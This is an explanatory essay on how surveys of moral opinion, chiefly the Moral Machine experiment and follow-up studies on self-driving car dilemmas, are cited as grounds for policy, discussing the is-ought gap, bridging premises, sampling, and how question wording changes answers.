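# How surveys of moral opinion get cited as grounds for policy

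## How does a finding about moral opinion differ from a moral rule?

In surveys of moral opinion, people judge what is right or wrong in some situation, usually a hard one, and researchers report how the answers divide. Such surveys have covered assisted suicide, medical research with stored blood and tissue, and what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid hitting someone. The best known of the car surveys is the Moral Machine, an online study in which visitors chose whom the car should spare. It opened in 2016 and appeared in *Nature* in 2018. Regulators, standards bodies, campaigners and AI companies cite such surveys when they write rules or argue for them. A well-run survey can establish what people think, but not whether they are correct or whether a rule should follow their view.

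Descriptive ethics is the study of what people believe is right or wrong, without judging whether those beliefs are correct. *Empirical research in medical ethics* gives the example of a 2007 survey in which Craig and colleagues asked 1,052 physicians in the US state of Vermont about physician-assisted suicide. The physicians were sharply divided over legalisation, and about half said they would take part if the practice became legal. Craig and colleagues concluded only that they had identified some influences on physicians' opinions and some points on which compromise was unlikely.

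A normative claim is about what ought to be done or what a rule ought to require. "Vermont should legalise assisted suicide" and "Vermont should keep it illegal" are both normative claims, and both are consistent with everything the 1,052 physicians reported.

### The is-ought gap

The classic statement of the difference comes from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, in Book III, Part I of the *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume noticed that writers on morality would reason for a while about God or human affairs in sentences built on "is" and "is not", then switch without comment to using "ought" in every sentence. It seemed to him "altogether inconceivable, how this new relation can be a deduction from others" of a different kind, and he asked writers who made the switch to give a reason for it. Philosophers now call the distance between the two kinds of sentence the is-ought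 gap.

Scholars dispute what Hume meant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the dominant twentieth-century reading of the passage is that no evaluative conclusion follows validly from purely factual premises, a thesis R. M. Hare and others named "Hume's Law". Other interpreters think Hume meant only that people cannot first discover virtue and vice by reasoning alone and need feelings of approval and disapproval to do it. They add that Hume often drew moral conclusions from facts about what observers approve of.

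On that second reading, Hume's view supports the use of opinion surveys only up to a point. The approval that mattered to Hume came from people who had set aside their own interests and corrected for their partiality towards those close to them, and someone answering an online questionnaire may not have done either. Readers of policy documents don't need to settle the scholarly dispute, because the rest of the argument depends only on Hume's request for a reason.

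### One argument and its missing step

Take an argument that sounds natural enough in conversation:

1. Most respondents say that a self-driving car should spare a child over an old person when it must hit one of them.
2. Therefore manufacturers should program cars to spare the child.

Someone can accept line 1 and reject line 2 without contradicting herself. She may think that a person's age should never count, or that a car should brake in its lane and make no choice. A bigger sample makes line 1 more certain but does not establish line 2, and neither does a more sophisticated way of combining the answers. Some researchers have proposed formal voting methods for this, but *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that preferences amount to facts, so it is doubtful that any way of adding them up can produce an "ought".

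The argument lacks a bridging premise: the extra assumption needed to get from "most people think X" to "policy should require X". With one in place it runs:

1. Most respondents say that a self-driving car should spare a child over an old person when it must hit one of them.
2. If most people think that a car should act a certain way in such a crash, manufacturers should program cars to act that way.
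3. Therefore manufacturers should program cars to spare the child.

Now the reasoning is valid, and anyone who accepts the first two lines is stuck with the last. But the whole dispute has moved into line 2, which the survey did not test. Why would anyone believe it? There are at least three candidates for a justification:

- The majority is usually right about such things.
- The majority is entitled to decide, right or wrong.
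- The public will reject any other rule.

People run these together constantly, and they are very different claims.

Anyone who holds that the majority is usually right is treating survey answers as evidence of what is morally true. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) note that philosophers often give an intuition more credit when it is very widely held, even across cultures, provided that nobody has traced it to bias. They also give reasons to distrust common intuitions, since belief in the inferiority of women was once nearly universal, and people's answers to dilemmas about whom to sacrifice can shift with their mood or the wording. Even if the majority is right, the law does not demand everything that morality does, so somebody still has to explain why this judgment belongs in a regulation.

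The claim that the majority is entitled to decide doesn't depend on the majority judging well, since voters can choose badly and keep their authority. Savulescu and colleagues argue that in a liberal democracy a policy's legitimacy depends on the public having a role in shaping it, and that agreement with public preferences is at least some reason in a policy's favour. They add that a law without public support can be legitimate if the public elected the people who made it. The authority therefore seems to come from the process, and it is far from obvious that an online survey of whoever visits the site is the right kind of process. *What should AI see?* (2022) similarly concludes that moral intuitions, whether one person's or a majority's, are a limited guide to what ought to be the case, but that surveys have an ethical role because the wider public needs to be included in deliberation.

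The prediction that the public will reject any other rule differs from the others because it is another factual claim. Even if it is true, it supports a policy only when combined with a normative claim, perhaps that getting safer cars onto the road matters more than getting this particular rule right. It also calls for different evidence, because people may not be willing to buy what they call right. Savulescu and colleagues describe earlier work by the Moral Machine researchers in which 76 percent of participants preferred cars that would save the most lives in a crash. On a scale of 1 to 100, the participants' median willingness to buy such a car was 19 if it might sacrifice them, compared with 50 for a car that protected them and their families. Asking people which design is right is therefore a poor way to predict which one they will buy. A regulator who trusts the prediction could drop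 the unpopular rule, but Savulescu and colleagues would have governments keep the more ethical design and use incentives, or even coercion, to get people to accept it.

Many authors move from a finding about moral opinion to a moral rule without supplying the premise that connects them. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) finds that this leap from "is" to "ought" is common in machine ethics, the field that tries to build ethical decision-making into software. Researchers there may score a program by how closely its choices match the average survey answer, and then call a high score ethical behaviour. LaCroix objects that this treats survey data as a proxy for moral facts, when the score measures only agreement with other people.

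### Why opinion data still count

Surveys can still be relevant to policy, but the argument needs a sound premise connecting what people think to what should be done. Suppose a town council has promised to give a new park whichever name wins a poll of residents. Once a name wins, the council ought to use it, and the poll result is an essential part of the reason. This reasoning involves no fallacy, because everyone can see that it also relies on the premise that councils should keep their promises. In cases of moral opinion, the connecting premise is rarely as visible or as easy to accept. Later sections cover whether any such premise can support a rule about who gets hurt.

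Opinion data can also inform policy without deciding it. *Lessons from HeLa Cells*, a review of ethics and policy for research on human tissue, argues that public opinion alone should not dictate policy, partly because an attitude may come from intense reflection or from misunderstanding and selfishness. But it still considers understanding public views vital. Asking people can reveal ethical problems that experts had missed and steer policymakers away from solutions that many would refuse. The review cites the destruction of millions of newborn blood samples as a warning of what can happen when public views are neglected.

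Researchers who work with such data mostly take this middle position. Mihailov, Provoost and Wangmo (2022), in *Acceptable objectives of empirical research in bioethics*, analysed interviews with 25 of them about eight possible aims for their work. All 25 accepted the aims of understanding the context of an issue and identifying ethical problems in practice, but they split 16 to 9 on drawing normative recommendations. They tended to treat the is-ought gap as a warning sign rather than a barrier, and one who approved of drawing recommendations added the condition "only with a bridging theory". Twenty-five people cannot represent a whole field, but the condition is right, and the field has many theories that could meet it. *Using symbiotic empirical ethics to explore the significance of relationships* cites a systematic review by Rachel Davies and colleagues, who found 33 distinct methodologies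 in 33 publications, which suggests that none is yet generally accepted.

### Four uses of a survey

How much argument a document needs to connect a survey finding to a policy depends on how the drafters use the survey. Four uses cover most cases. The sample sentences are invented.

| Use | What it means | Sample sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Use as context | Citing a survey only to show that a question exists or is disputed | "Surveys show that people disagree about whom an automated car should protect in an unavoidable crash." |
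| Use as a forecast | Citing a survey to predict whether the public will accept a technology or a rule | "Survey answers suggest that many buyers will refuse a car that might sacrifice its passengers." |
| Use as moral evidence | Citing a survey as one consideration to weigh against principles, law and expert argument | "We gave some weight to the wide preference for sparing children, but the legal principle of equal treatment weighed more." |
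| Use as a mandate | Citing a survey as sufficient reason for a rule | "Because most people would spare the child, manufacturers must program their cars to do the same." |

Drafters who cite a survey only as context need no bridging premise, because no normative claim rests on the survey. Those who use it to forecast whether people will accept a policy need one only if they turn the forecast into a recommendation, and they should then explain why acceptance matters so much. Using a survey as moral evidence depends on the modest premise that wide agreement counts for something. *Experimental philosophical bioethics and normative inference* defends roughly this premise, arguing that the most popular conclusion is not always the most justified one, but that under certain conditions a prevalent and robust judgment can be one reason in favour of a claim, though better reasons may defeat it. Using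 a survey as a mandate requires the strong premise that majority opinion is enough by itself. This use is not always a mistake, because a drafter could state the premise openly and argue for it.

The most useful way to tell how a policy document uses a survey is to remove the survey and see what loses support. If the drafters used it as context, the document loses some background, but every recommendation stands. If they used it as a forecast, a prediction about sales or public trust loses its support. If they used it as moral evidence, the case for the rule becomes somewhat weaker or stronger, but other reasons remain. If they used it as a mandate, the rule has no justification left.

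A passage's wording also helps show how it uses a survey. "Would buy" and "would accept" point to a forecast, while "believe it is right" points to one of the moral uses. One way to tell moral evidence from a mandate is to check whether other considerations could have outweighed the survey's findings. Drafters who weighed public opinion will usually name what they weighed it against, and may have overruled the public on some point. Classifying each passage is safer than classifying the whole document, since the same survey can be harmless background in an introduction and the sole support for a requirement forty pages later.

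Often, however, there is too little text to test. Consider another invented sentence, "Public preferences should inform the design of automated vehicles", followed by a reference to a survey. "Inform" could mean that designers should know about the preferences, expect trouble if they ignore them, give them some weight, or obey them. Mihailov and colleagues noticed the same word in their interviews. Researchers who were reluctant to speak of "drawing" or "justifying" norms from data were comfortable with data that "informed" norms, although both descriptions leave the same problem of getting from "is" to "ought". This is an old difficulty in medical ethics. In *Ethics by opinion poll?*, Salloch, Vollmann and Schildmann (2014) observed that it is not always clear how studies of moral attitudes add to a normative discipline, even when they contribute a great deal.

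The position of a citation can also mislead. In "Automated cars will face moral dilemmas and should protect children first", a citation at the end of the sentence may support the part about dilemmas, the part about children, or both, and the drafters may never have considered which. From that sentence alone, a reader can conclude at most that the drafters used a poll as context, and cannot fairly accuse them of treating it as a mandate.

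## What did the Moral Machine study find, and how did its authors say it should be used?

Three of the Moral Machine study's authors had already surveyed opinion about self-driving cars on a far smaller scale. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Science*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) reported six online surveys. They recruited 1,928 US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them 25 cents each.

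### The 2016 surveys

Savulescu and colleagues cite the finding that 76 percent of participants favoured the car that would save more lives. That finding comes from the first survey, in which only 182 participants chose between a car killing its one passenger and killing ten pedestrians. A second survey varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23 percent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved. So participants were judging by the number of lives saved, not by a general rule that passengers should give way to pedestrians.

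Participants answered differently when asked about buying a car. The gap in willingness to buy that Savulescu and colleagues describe comes from the third survey, in which some participants imagined riding with a relative who would die with them. Even these participants tended to rate the sacrifice as moral. In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points among several programs. They gave a program that would kill the passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars, and 33 for use in their own. Bonnefon and colleagues called this a social dilemma, because people want others to buy cars that would sacrifice their passengers but prefer to ride in cars that protect them.

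Laws are the usual remedy for a social dilemma, so the last two surveys asked about legal enforcement, and participants disliked it. Their average agreement stayed below the midpoint of the scale even when the program would save ten lives. The median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without regulation and 21 with it.

Bonnefon and colleagues warned, based on these answers, that regulation "may be necessary but also counterproductive", and they did not propose a rule. Self-driving cars could prevent many ordinary crashes. If a law requiring the cars to sacrifice their passengers to save others put buyers off for years, the delay might cause more deaths than the requirement would prevent. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints the published wording with explanatory notes.

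This uses the survey as a forecast. It supports advice only if we also assume that fewer deaths are better, which few people will dispute. The forecast is less certain than that assumption, because participants were guessing about a product they could not yet buy. Bonnefon and colleagues cautioned that the gap reflected public feeling at the very start of a new issue and might not last.

### How the Moral Machine worked

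The 2016 surveys tested a few factors at a time. To test many at once, and in many countries, the researchers needed far more answers than ordinary surveys could supply, so they built a website that people would visit for its own sake. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, describe it as a "serious game". It opened on 23 June 2016, and their analysis covers answers up to 20 December 2017. A session ran like this:

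1. The visitor sees a drawing of a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. If it stays on course it will kill one group of characters, and if it swerves it will kill another.
2. The visitor clicks on the outcome she prefers, and the next dilemma appears.
3. After 13 dilemmas, the site shows how her choices compare with the average of other visitors, and she can share the result with friends.
4. An optional questionnaire asks about her age, gender, income, education, politics and religion.

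The dilemmas tested nine factors. Six concerned the characters: species (people or pets), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. Each session contained two dilemmas on each of these six, plus one that was entirely random. The other three factors varied across all the dilemmas: whether sparing a group required the car to swerve, whether the people at risk were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The combinations came to about 26 million possible dilemmas.

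Visitors had no third option. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) explain that they deliberately left out the option of driving more slowly and stopping safely because they wanted people to face a hard choice. A visitor who thought the car should just brake in its lane could not record that view. A visitor who thought age should never count could not record that view either. She could only ignore age and choose on some other basis, and her answers would look like those of someone who had no objection to counting age but cared more about something else.

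### What a gap of 0.49 means

Awad and colleagues measured each preference as the difference between two probabilities. For age, they took the probability that visitors spared the younger group and subtracted the probability that they spared the older group, averaging over everything else that varied, such as whether the car had to swerve. This difference, called the average marginal component effect, was 0.49 for age.

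That number is easy to misread as 49 percent support. In every age dilemma one side was younger, and visitors had to spare exactly one side. If they spared the younger side in a share *p* of these dilemmas, they spared the older side in the remaining 1 − *p*. The arithmetic is then short:

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 0.49, so 2*p* = 1.49, and *p* = 0.745.

Visitors spared the younger side in roughly 75 percent of the matched choices and the older side in 25 percent. Because these are shares of choices rather than people, the split would be the same whether three-quarters of visitors always spared the younger side or every visitor did so three times out of four.

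"Younger" also covers more than children. According to the paper's supplement, the age dilemmas matched children with adults, adults with elderly people, and children with elderly people. The 0.49 averages over all of these, so it does not directly measure support for sparing a child over a pensioner.

The size of the gap also depends on which dilemmas the researchers included. The main analysis left out dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, such as children against children. In the supplement, Awad and colleagues note that giving such pairs equal weight would halve the effect of age. Visitors would still spare the younger side about 75 percent of the time when the ages differed, but a young group facing another young group can survive only half the time. Averaging the two gives about 62 percent for the young and 38 percent for the old, a gap of about 0.25, even though no one's opinion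 has changed. The reported gap of 0.49 therefore partly reflects the design of the website, and is not a pure measure of how strongly the world prefers to spare the young.

Visitors most strongly preferred sparing people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They moderately preferred sparing pedestrians who crossed legally, and had weaker preferences for sparing people of higher status, fit people and women. Their weakest preference was for letting the car stay on course, with a gap of 0.06, or a split of 53 to 47.

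### Who answered

The study collected 39.61 million decisions from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. The participants were internet users who heard about the site and chose to visit, not a sample selected to represent any population. Most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college, and 27 percent of those who gave their details were female. A large sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for differences between people who visit such a site and people who don't.

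To estimate how much this mattered, Awad and colleagues reweighted the answers of US visitors who had filled in the questionnaire to match census data on age, gender, income and education. Every effect kept its direction and rank except the small preference for pedestrians over passengers. But the method assumes that, for example, women who took the test think like women who did not, and Awad and colleagues concede in the supplement that it cannot show what a representative sample would have answered. They also applied it only to the US data.

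Any global preference also depends on how countries are weighted. The published averages give more weight to countries that sent more visitors. The researchers could instead have weighted countries by population, or counted every country equally, which would give Luxembourg as much influence as India. They considered each option "both justifiable and open to criticism".

To compare countries, they kept the 130 that had at least 100 respondents, scored each one on the nine preferences, and used an algorithm to group countries with similar scores. Three clusters emerged:

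- **Western:** North America and many European countries.
- **Eastern:** countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- **Southern:** Latin America, together with France and some places with French influence.

The preference for sparing the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Visitors from the Southern cluster also showed a marked preference for sparing women and a weaker one for sparing people over pets. These are mostly differences of degree. Because the scores compare each country with the average country, a low Eastern score on age indicates a weaker preference for the young, not a preference for the old.

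Awad and colleagues were reassured that culturally similar countries gave similar answers. They also found that visitors from countries with a stronger rule of law were less inclined to spare jaywalkers. These patterns suggest that the clicks were meaningful, but they do not show that the visitors were typical of their countries, because young male graduates in neighbouring countries may also resemble one another.

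### The invitations and the caveats

Awad and colleagues' case for collecting these judgments starts from public acceptance. They argue that even if ethicists agreed about how cars should resolve dilemmas, the ethicists' work "would be useless if citizens were to disagree" and refuse to adopt the cars. They connect majority opinion to policy mainly by predicting that the public will reject a rule it dislikes, not by arguing that the majority is usually right.

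Straight after the results, Awad and colleagues write that the three strongest preferences may be "essential building blocks for machine ethics", or at least topics policymakers need to consider. Policymakers can consider a topic and still reject the popular answer, whereas calling a preference a building block implies that it will be part of the ethics finally adopted. The only reason given in that passage is that the preferences are strong, which justifies considering them but not adopting them. In their closing discussion, Awad and colleagues use a milder phrase, "building blocks for discussions", and add that policymakers may not endorse the preferences in the end.

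Awad and colleagues write that a strong preference for sparing children does not mean that policymakers should "necessarily go with public opinion", and that the public's ethical preferences "should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of ethical policy". Germany's 2017 rules, for example, prohibit distinctions by age. The firmest statement of this kind is in a footnote to the supplement, where Awad and colleagues write that they do not value any humans above others and "do not suggest that AVs [autonomous vehicles] should discriminate" on any of the site's classifications, which include age. The footnote is therefore consistent with the main text only if "building blocks" means topics.

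Awad and colleagues also warn policymakers not to embrace the data as "the final word on societal preferences," because their sample may not be representative. Unlike the caveats about authority, this one is about measurement. A good national survey could resolve it completely, but would not settle whether the preferences should bind anyone.

"The Moral Machine Experiment" also admits that its dilemmas were "technologically unrealistic". Each scenario specified with certainty who was a child and who would die. A real car would have to estimate both, and participants did not judge what it should do when its estimates might be wrong.

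Awad and colleagues go furthest, however, near the end of the paper, where they describe machine ethics as an opportunity for people to decide, as a community, what they believe to be right or wrong, and to ensure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences". Taken literally, this would turn the community's preferences into instructions for machines. The words "as a community" soften the proposal somewhat, since a community can deliberate before it decides, but the passage does not mention experts, law or the possibility that the community is mistaken.

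These passages are best checked against the version published in *Nature*. Both that version and the freely available accepted manuscript contain the sentences about building blocks and the final word, but the manuscript has a grander title, ending in "the Path to Universal Machine Ethics", and several cautions that the main text of the published article lacks. In the manuscript, Awad and colleagues hope that the experiment will prompt governments to "organize inclusive public consultations". They warn that policymakers cannot rely solely on global trends, that some of the preferences seem too weak to matter much in policy debates, and that opinions may change once self-driving cars start killing identifiable people.

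### What the authors said later

The researchers were blunter when they wrote for wider audiences. In *Your (Future) Car's Moral Compass*, published in Behavioral Scientist, they warned that the preferences "are not meant to instruct car programmers or regulators". They explained that the public can be biased or ill-informed, so its preferences may not make wise or just policy. They called some of their findings troubling, including the preference for sparing people of higher status.

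A second essay, Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, rejects the idea that whatever is popular is right. Its authors do not believe the preferences should be "directly translated into policy or handed off to engineers". They want the answers to inform policymakers qualitatively, alongside existing tools such as opinion polls and public comment periods. Bonnefon similarly stressed in VentureBeat's *Moral Machine is learning how we want self-driving cars to kill* that the site was no substitute for a real method of deciding what a society finds acceptable.

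The fullest defence is the 2020 article in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, in which Awad and colleagues reply to critics who think the public is too naive to consult. They agree that experts, not referendums, should settle ethical trade-offs, but argue that experts still need to know what citizens want, either to accommodate it or to prepare for friction when they don't. They add that when experts cannot agree, they may use citizens' preferences "as a tie-breaker".

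In the same article, Awad and colleagues answer the complaint that such crashes almost never happen. Suppose that conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One program for self-driving cars would cut the toll to 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and another to 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Both programs result in 20 deaths, so choosing between them means choosing who bears the risk, even if no car ever faces a dramatic dilemma. Small decisions, such as how much room to leave a cyclist, add up to such a choice over millions of miles. This is a good argument that the moral question is real, but it also limits what the survey can contribute. Awad and colleagues accept that their data do not solve this statistical problem and are only a starting point for studying it. In a footnote they add that the answers are not "sufficient, on their own" to inform the programming of cars.

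### Do the statements fit together?

The Moral Machine researchers think officials should find out what the public thinks, expect trouble if they depart from it, explain themselves when they do, and consider other grounds as well. Survey results would then serve both as context for a decision and as a forecast of how the public will react to it. Nearly all of the researchers' caveats are compatible with this advice. In *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan similarly argue that we need to understand people's moral preferences whether we think people should be "educated or accommodated".

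Even so, the authors sometimes predict reactions they did not measure. In the *Nature* paper they write that a strong backlash "will inevitably occur" when a self-driving car sacrifices children, but the website asked visitors which outcome they preferred, not how they would react to a news story. In the 2020 article they suggest that a rule favouring law-abiding pedestrians over jaywalkers might stir anger in the United States, Sweden and Britain. Visitors from everywhere in the study, including these three countries, preferred to spare the law-abiding. The preference was less strong in the three countries than in some other places, but that is weak evidence that the rule would anger people there.

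A few statements give public opinion a larger role than the caveats allow. One expresses the hope that machines will unerringly follow a community's preferences. In another, from the 2020 article, Awad and colleagues describe a main objective of crowdsourcing as finding "the best possible alignment between regulations and citizen preferences". They want this largely for trust and acceptance, but if alignment is the goal, every departure from public opinion counts as a drawback, and it is hard to see why officials should treat the preferences as mere information. A reader who wants to use the survey as a mandate could quote either statement accurately, but would have to ignore the surrounding text.

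The tiebreaker proposal is more careful, but it also goes beyond forecasting. If public preference settles a question on which experts are deadlocked, it has become a reason for the rule and is being used as moral evidence. This is consistent with denying that the public is the primary arbiter, because a tiebreaker applies only after other arguments have run out. But the proposal still needs a bridging premise to connect what the public prefers with what the rule should be. The closest is the suggestion in Behavioral Scientist that experts cannot know the public's interest without asking the public. That supports asking people, but it does not show that their answer to a dilemma about strangers reveals their interests, or that it should decide who is put at risk.

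A survey used to break a tie also has to report the relevant public's preference accurately, and this is where the sampling caveat matters most. In their essay, the authors recommend that local governments who want to understand reactions in their own countries run their own surveys with representative samples, perhaps using the Moral Machine as a starting point. By their standards, an official who wanted public opinion to break a tie would need to commission a new survey.

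## Do the answers change when the questions change?

A new survey would help an official who wanted to follow public opinion only if that opinion stayed much the same however the question was asked. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, a comment in *Nature*, argued that the Moral Machine had not measured an opinion of this kind. Visitors to the website seemed to want cars to value some lives above others, but they had no way to ask for equal treatment.

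### Adding a third answer

Bigman and Gray recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, in samples meant to match each country on age, gender and ethnicity, and excluded 647 who failed attention checks, leaving 2,352. They asked a direct question about each of eight factors, leaving out pets, and randomly divided participants into two groups. One group had to choose, for example, between killing elderly people to save children and killing children to save elderly people. The other group could also choose to treat the lives of children and elderly people equally.

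The results changed greatly when participants could also choose to treat both groups equally. When forced to choose between men and women, 87.7 percent saved the women, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9 percent chose it. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, report the figures for age from the supplement. When forced to choose, 96.1 percent of participants saved the children. When they could also choose equal treatment, 22.2 percent saved the children and 77.3 percent chose equal treatment.

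Even the forced answers depended on the format. In the Moral Machine, the gap for gender was 0.12, which means that visitors spared women in about 56 percent of matched choices. Bigman and Gray's figure was 87.7 percent. Both results favored women, but Moral Machine visitors could also consider whether the car had to swerve or who was crossing legally. When the only difference between the options is gender, even a slight preference can produce a large majority.

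The third answer had an obvious flaw, as it was the only one that did not mention killing. In a second study, of 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray therefore reworded it to describe a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment fell to 61.1 percent on age but stayed at 92.6 percent on gender and 84.7 percent on social status. On lawfulness, 53.1 percent now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

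In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as how many people were at risk, while the other's also depended on features such as age, gender and status. The first car won 89.9 percent of the vote. This is weaker evidence about age than it seems, because anyone who wanted cars to favour children but not the rich had to reject the second car.

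### The reply

Awad and colleagues conceded in a reply in the same issue that visitors had no explicit way to ask for equality, but pointed out that anyone who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it when choosing. If millions had done so, age would have ranked last among the nine factors, but it ranked third. The ranking shows that age influenced the choices, but a visitor who would rather cars didn't consider age might still save the child when forced to choose.

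Their second objection was about wording. The equality answer could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much less attractive. They noted that Bigman and Gray's own rewording cut support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

Awad and colleagues also released unpublished data. After the 13 dilemmas, visitors could open a page with nine sliders, one for each factor, and set how much each should matter. A visitor who wanted cars to ignore age could leave the age slider at the midpoint or move it there. The 585,531 users still favoured people over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and lawful pedestrians over jaywalkers, which were the four strongest preferences in the dilemmas. For gender, fitness, swerving and passengers against pedestrians, the most common setting was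 equality. The one clear reversal was on status, where visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but asked for equal treatment on the slider. The researchers thought these visitors would probably be unhappy if cars acted on the bias in their choices.

However, each slider started at an estimate of the user's preference, based on the dilemmas she had just answered, rather than at the midpoint. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suggest that users may have been reluctant to contradict themselves. Nearly everyone moved at least one slider, so users were not simply accepting the defaults, but they could still have stayed close to them. The slider users were also the same self-selected visitors, minus those who skipped the page.

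The two teams therefore largely agree about gender and status, but they still disagree about age. The slider responses again showed a strong preference for the young, while most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted equal treatment.

### What would an impartial car do?

"Treat them equally" doesn't specify what the car should do. If it is heading for a woman and can swerve only into a man, it has to hit one of them. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people want impartiality, meaning that personal characteristics should not influence the decision. Impartiality rules out those characteristics as reasons, but the car still needs a rule for choosing. It could stay on course, pick at random, or alternate between swerving and not swerving from one crash to the next.

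They tested these rules on 102 people, who each judged nine dilemmas. Staying on course was the most popular, chosen 76 percent of the time, against 67 percent for random choice and 61 percent for alternating. On age, the impartial answers lost their majority, as a comparison with the earlier studies shows:

| Study | Third answer offered | Chose it on gender | Chose it on age |
|---|---|---|---|
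| Bigman and Gray, first study | Treat both groups' lives equally | 98% | 77% |
| Bigman and Gray, second study | Decide whom to kill without considering personal features | 93% | 61% |
| Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman | Stay on course, choose at random, or alternate (average of the three) | 90% | 41% |

Fewer people chose the third answer for age the more plainly it described a death. The share fell from 61 to 41 percent, though wording may not explain the whole drop, because the last sample was small and the studies differed in other ways. Still, Bigman is an author of both papers, and in the later one 59 percent of answers on age favoured saving the young.

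### Who answered

People chose whether to visit the Moral Machine, and visitors then chose whether to describe themselves in its questionnaire. According to *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025), the demographic data cover 463,675 users, about one in five of the site's visitors.

More representative samples have nevertheless produced much of the same pattern. Bigman and Gray's forced-choice group was far closer to the general population than the website's visitors were, and its preferences were in the same directions. The shortage of older people and women on the site does not seem to explain the main results, at least in the United States and Britain.

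*Should it stay, or swerve?* (Habla, Kataria and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,317 people in Sweden, from a sample balanced by sex, age and education. In the survey's scenario, a rock falls in front of a self-driving car, which can either hit the rock and kill its passengers or swerve and kill pedestrians on a crossing. Respondents spared the pedestrians in 78 percent of choices. This share fell to 61 percent when the pedestrians were crossing on a red light and rose to 89 percent when they were ten-year-old children. The preferences for the young and the law-abiding therefore appeared again in a sample that was not recruited through a game.

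The preference for saving more lives was less simple in this survey. Respondents saved the larger group in about two-thirds of the choices where the numbers differed, but only 20 percent of respondents did so every time. Habla and colleagues estimate that the average respondent would let three passengers die rather than swerve into one lawful pedestrian, but would swerve to save four. Some of this may be reluctance to swerve, since the car in this survey could hit pedestrians only by swerving. The Moral Machine could separate that reluctance from concern for pedestrians because it varied which group was in the car's path.

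### Small risks instead of certain deaths

Real cars mostly distribute small risks, for instance through how much room they leave other road users. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) asked a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany to make this kind of choice. Participants slid a self-driving car left or right between two other road users. Any collision would kill everyone involved, but collisions were very unlikely, and least likely if the car kept to the middle.

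On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, accepting a higher overall chance of a crash so that fewer people would die if one happened. They did much the same when they imagined riding in the self-driving car themselves, even though this increased their own risk. In a follow-up study, 92 percent of participants correctly said that the middle was safest for them, so misunderstanding probably does not explain the result.

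This is hard to reconcile with the social dilemma that Bonnefon and colleagues found in 2016. People may accept a small extra risk to protect others and still refuse to buy a car that would certainly kill them. But Krügel and Uhl asked participants where the car should drive, not which car they would buy, so the gap between approving and buying could still reappear when people shop for a car.

*The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (2025) later extended the work to almost 11,000 people in eight countries. It reports strikingly similar preferences across cultures, and that the vast majority in every country departed from simply minimising the chance of an accident. The Moral Machine's three cultural clusters may therefore matter less for ordinary driving than for dramatic crashes. The two results are compatible, since people can agree about safe distances and still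 disagree about whether age should count.

Even moral judgments about ordinary traffic can change with how the situation is presented. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, had 457 professional ethicists judge human drivers in everyday situations, such as a parent approaching a yellow light on the way to school. Half read the story and half watched it as an animated video. On a ten-point scale, those who watched rated drivers who obeyed the rules higher than those who broke them (4.94 to 3.28), while those who read rated the rule-breakers higher (5.17 to 3.79).

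Cecchini and colleagues had not predicted the reversal and could not explain it. It also conflicts with an earlier study using similar written stories, *Morality on the road* (2025), so it may not replicate. The format may matter less in life-and-death dilemmas. *How does the method change what we measure?* found traffic dilemmas in virtual reality and in text broadly comparable.

### Whose seat, and how much time

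Answers also change with the role people imagine for themselves. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* reports that people who judged as pedestrians were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those who judged as passengers were the least. Everyone was more willing when it would save more pedestrians, but the gap between these two groups remained. A survey that asks citizens to judge as observers will therefore get different answers from one that asks them to judge as passengers.

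Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether the time people had to answer affected their choices in a dilemma between one passenger and one pedestrian. Of those told to answer within five seconds, 21.5 percent sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5 percent of those given 30 seconds. They found the same pattern in three further studies. But the first study excluded a quarter of participants for answering too slowly in the hurried group or too quickly in the other, so part of the difference may reflect who remained. Most people in both groups spared the pedestrian.

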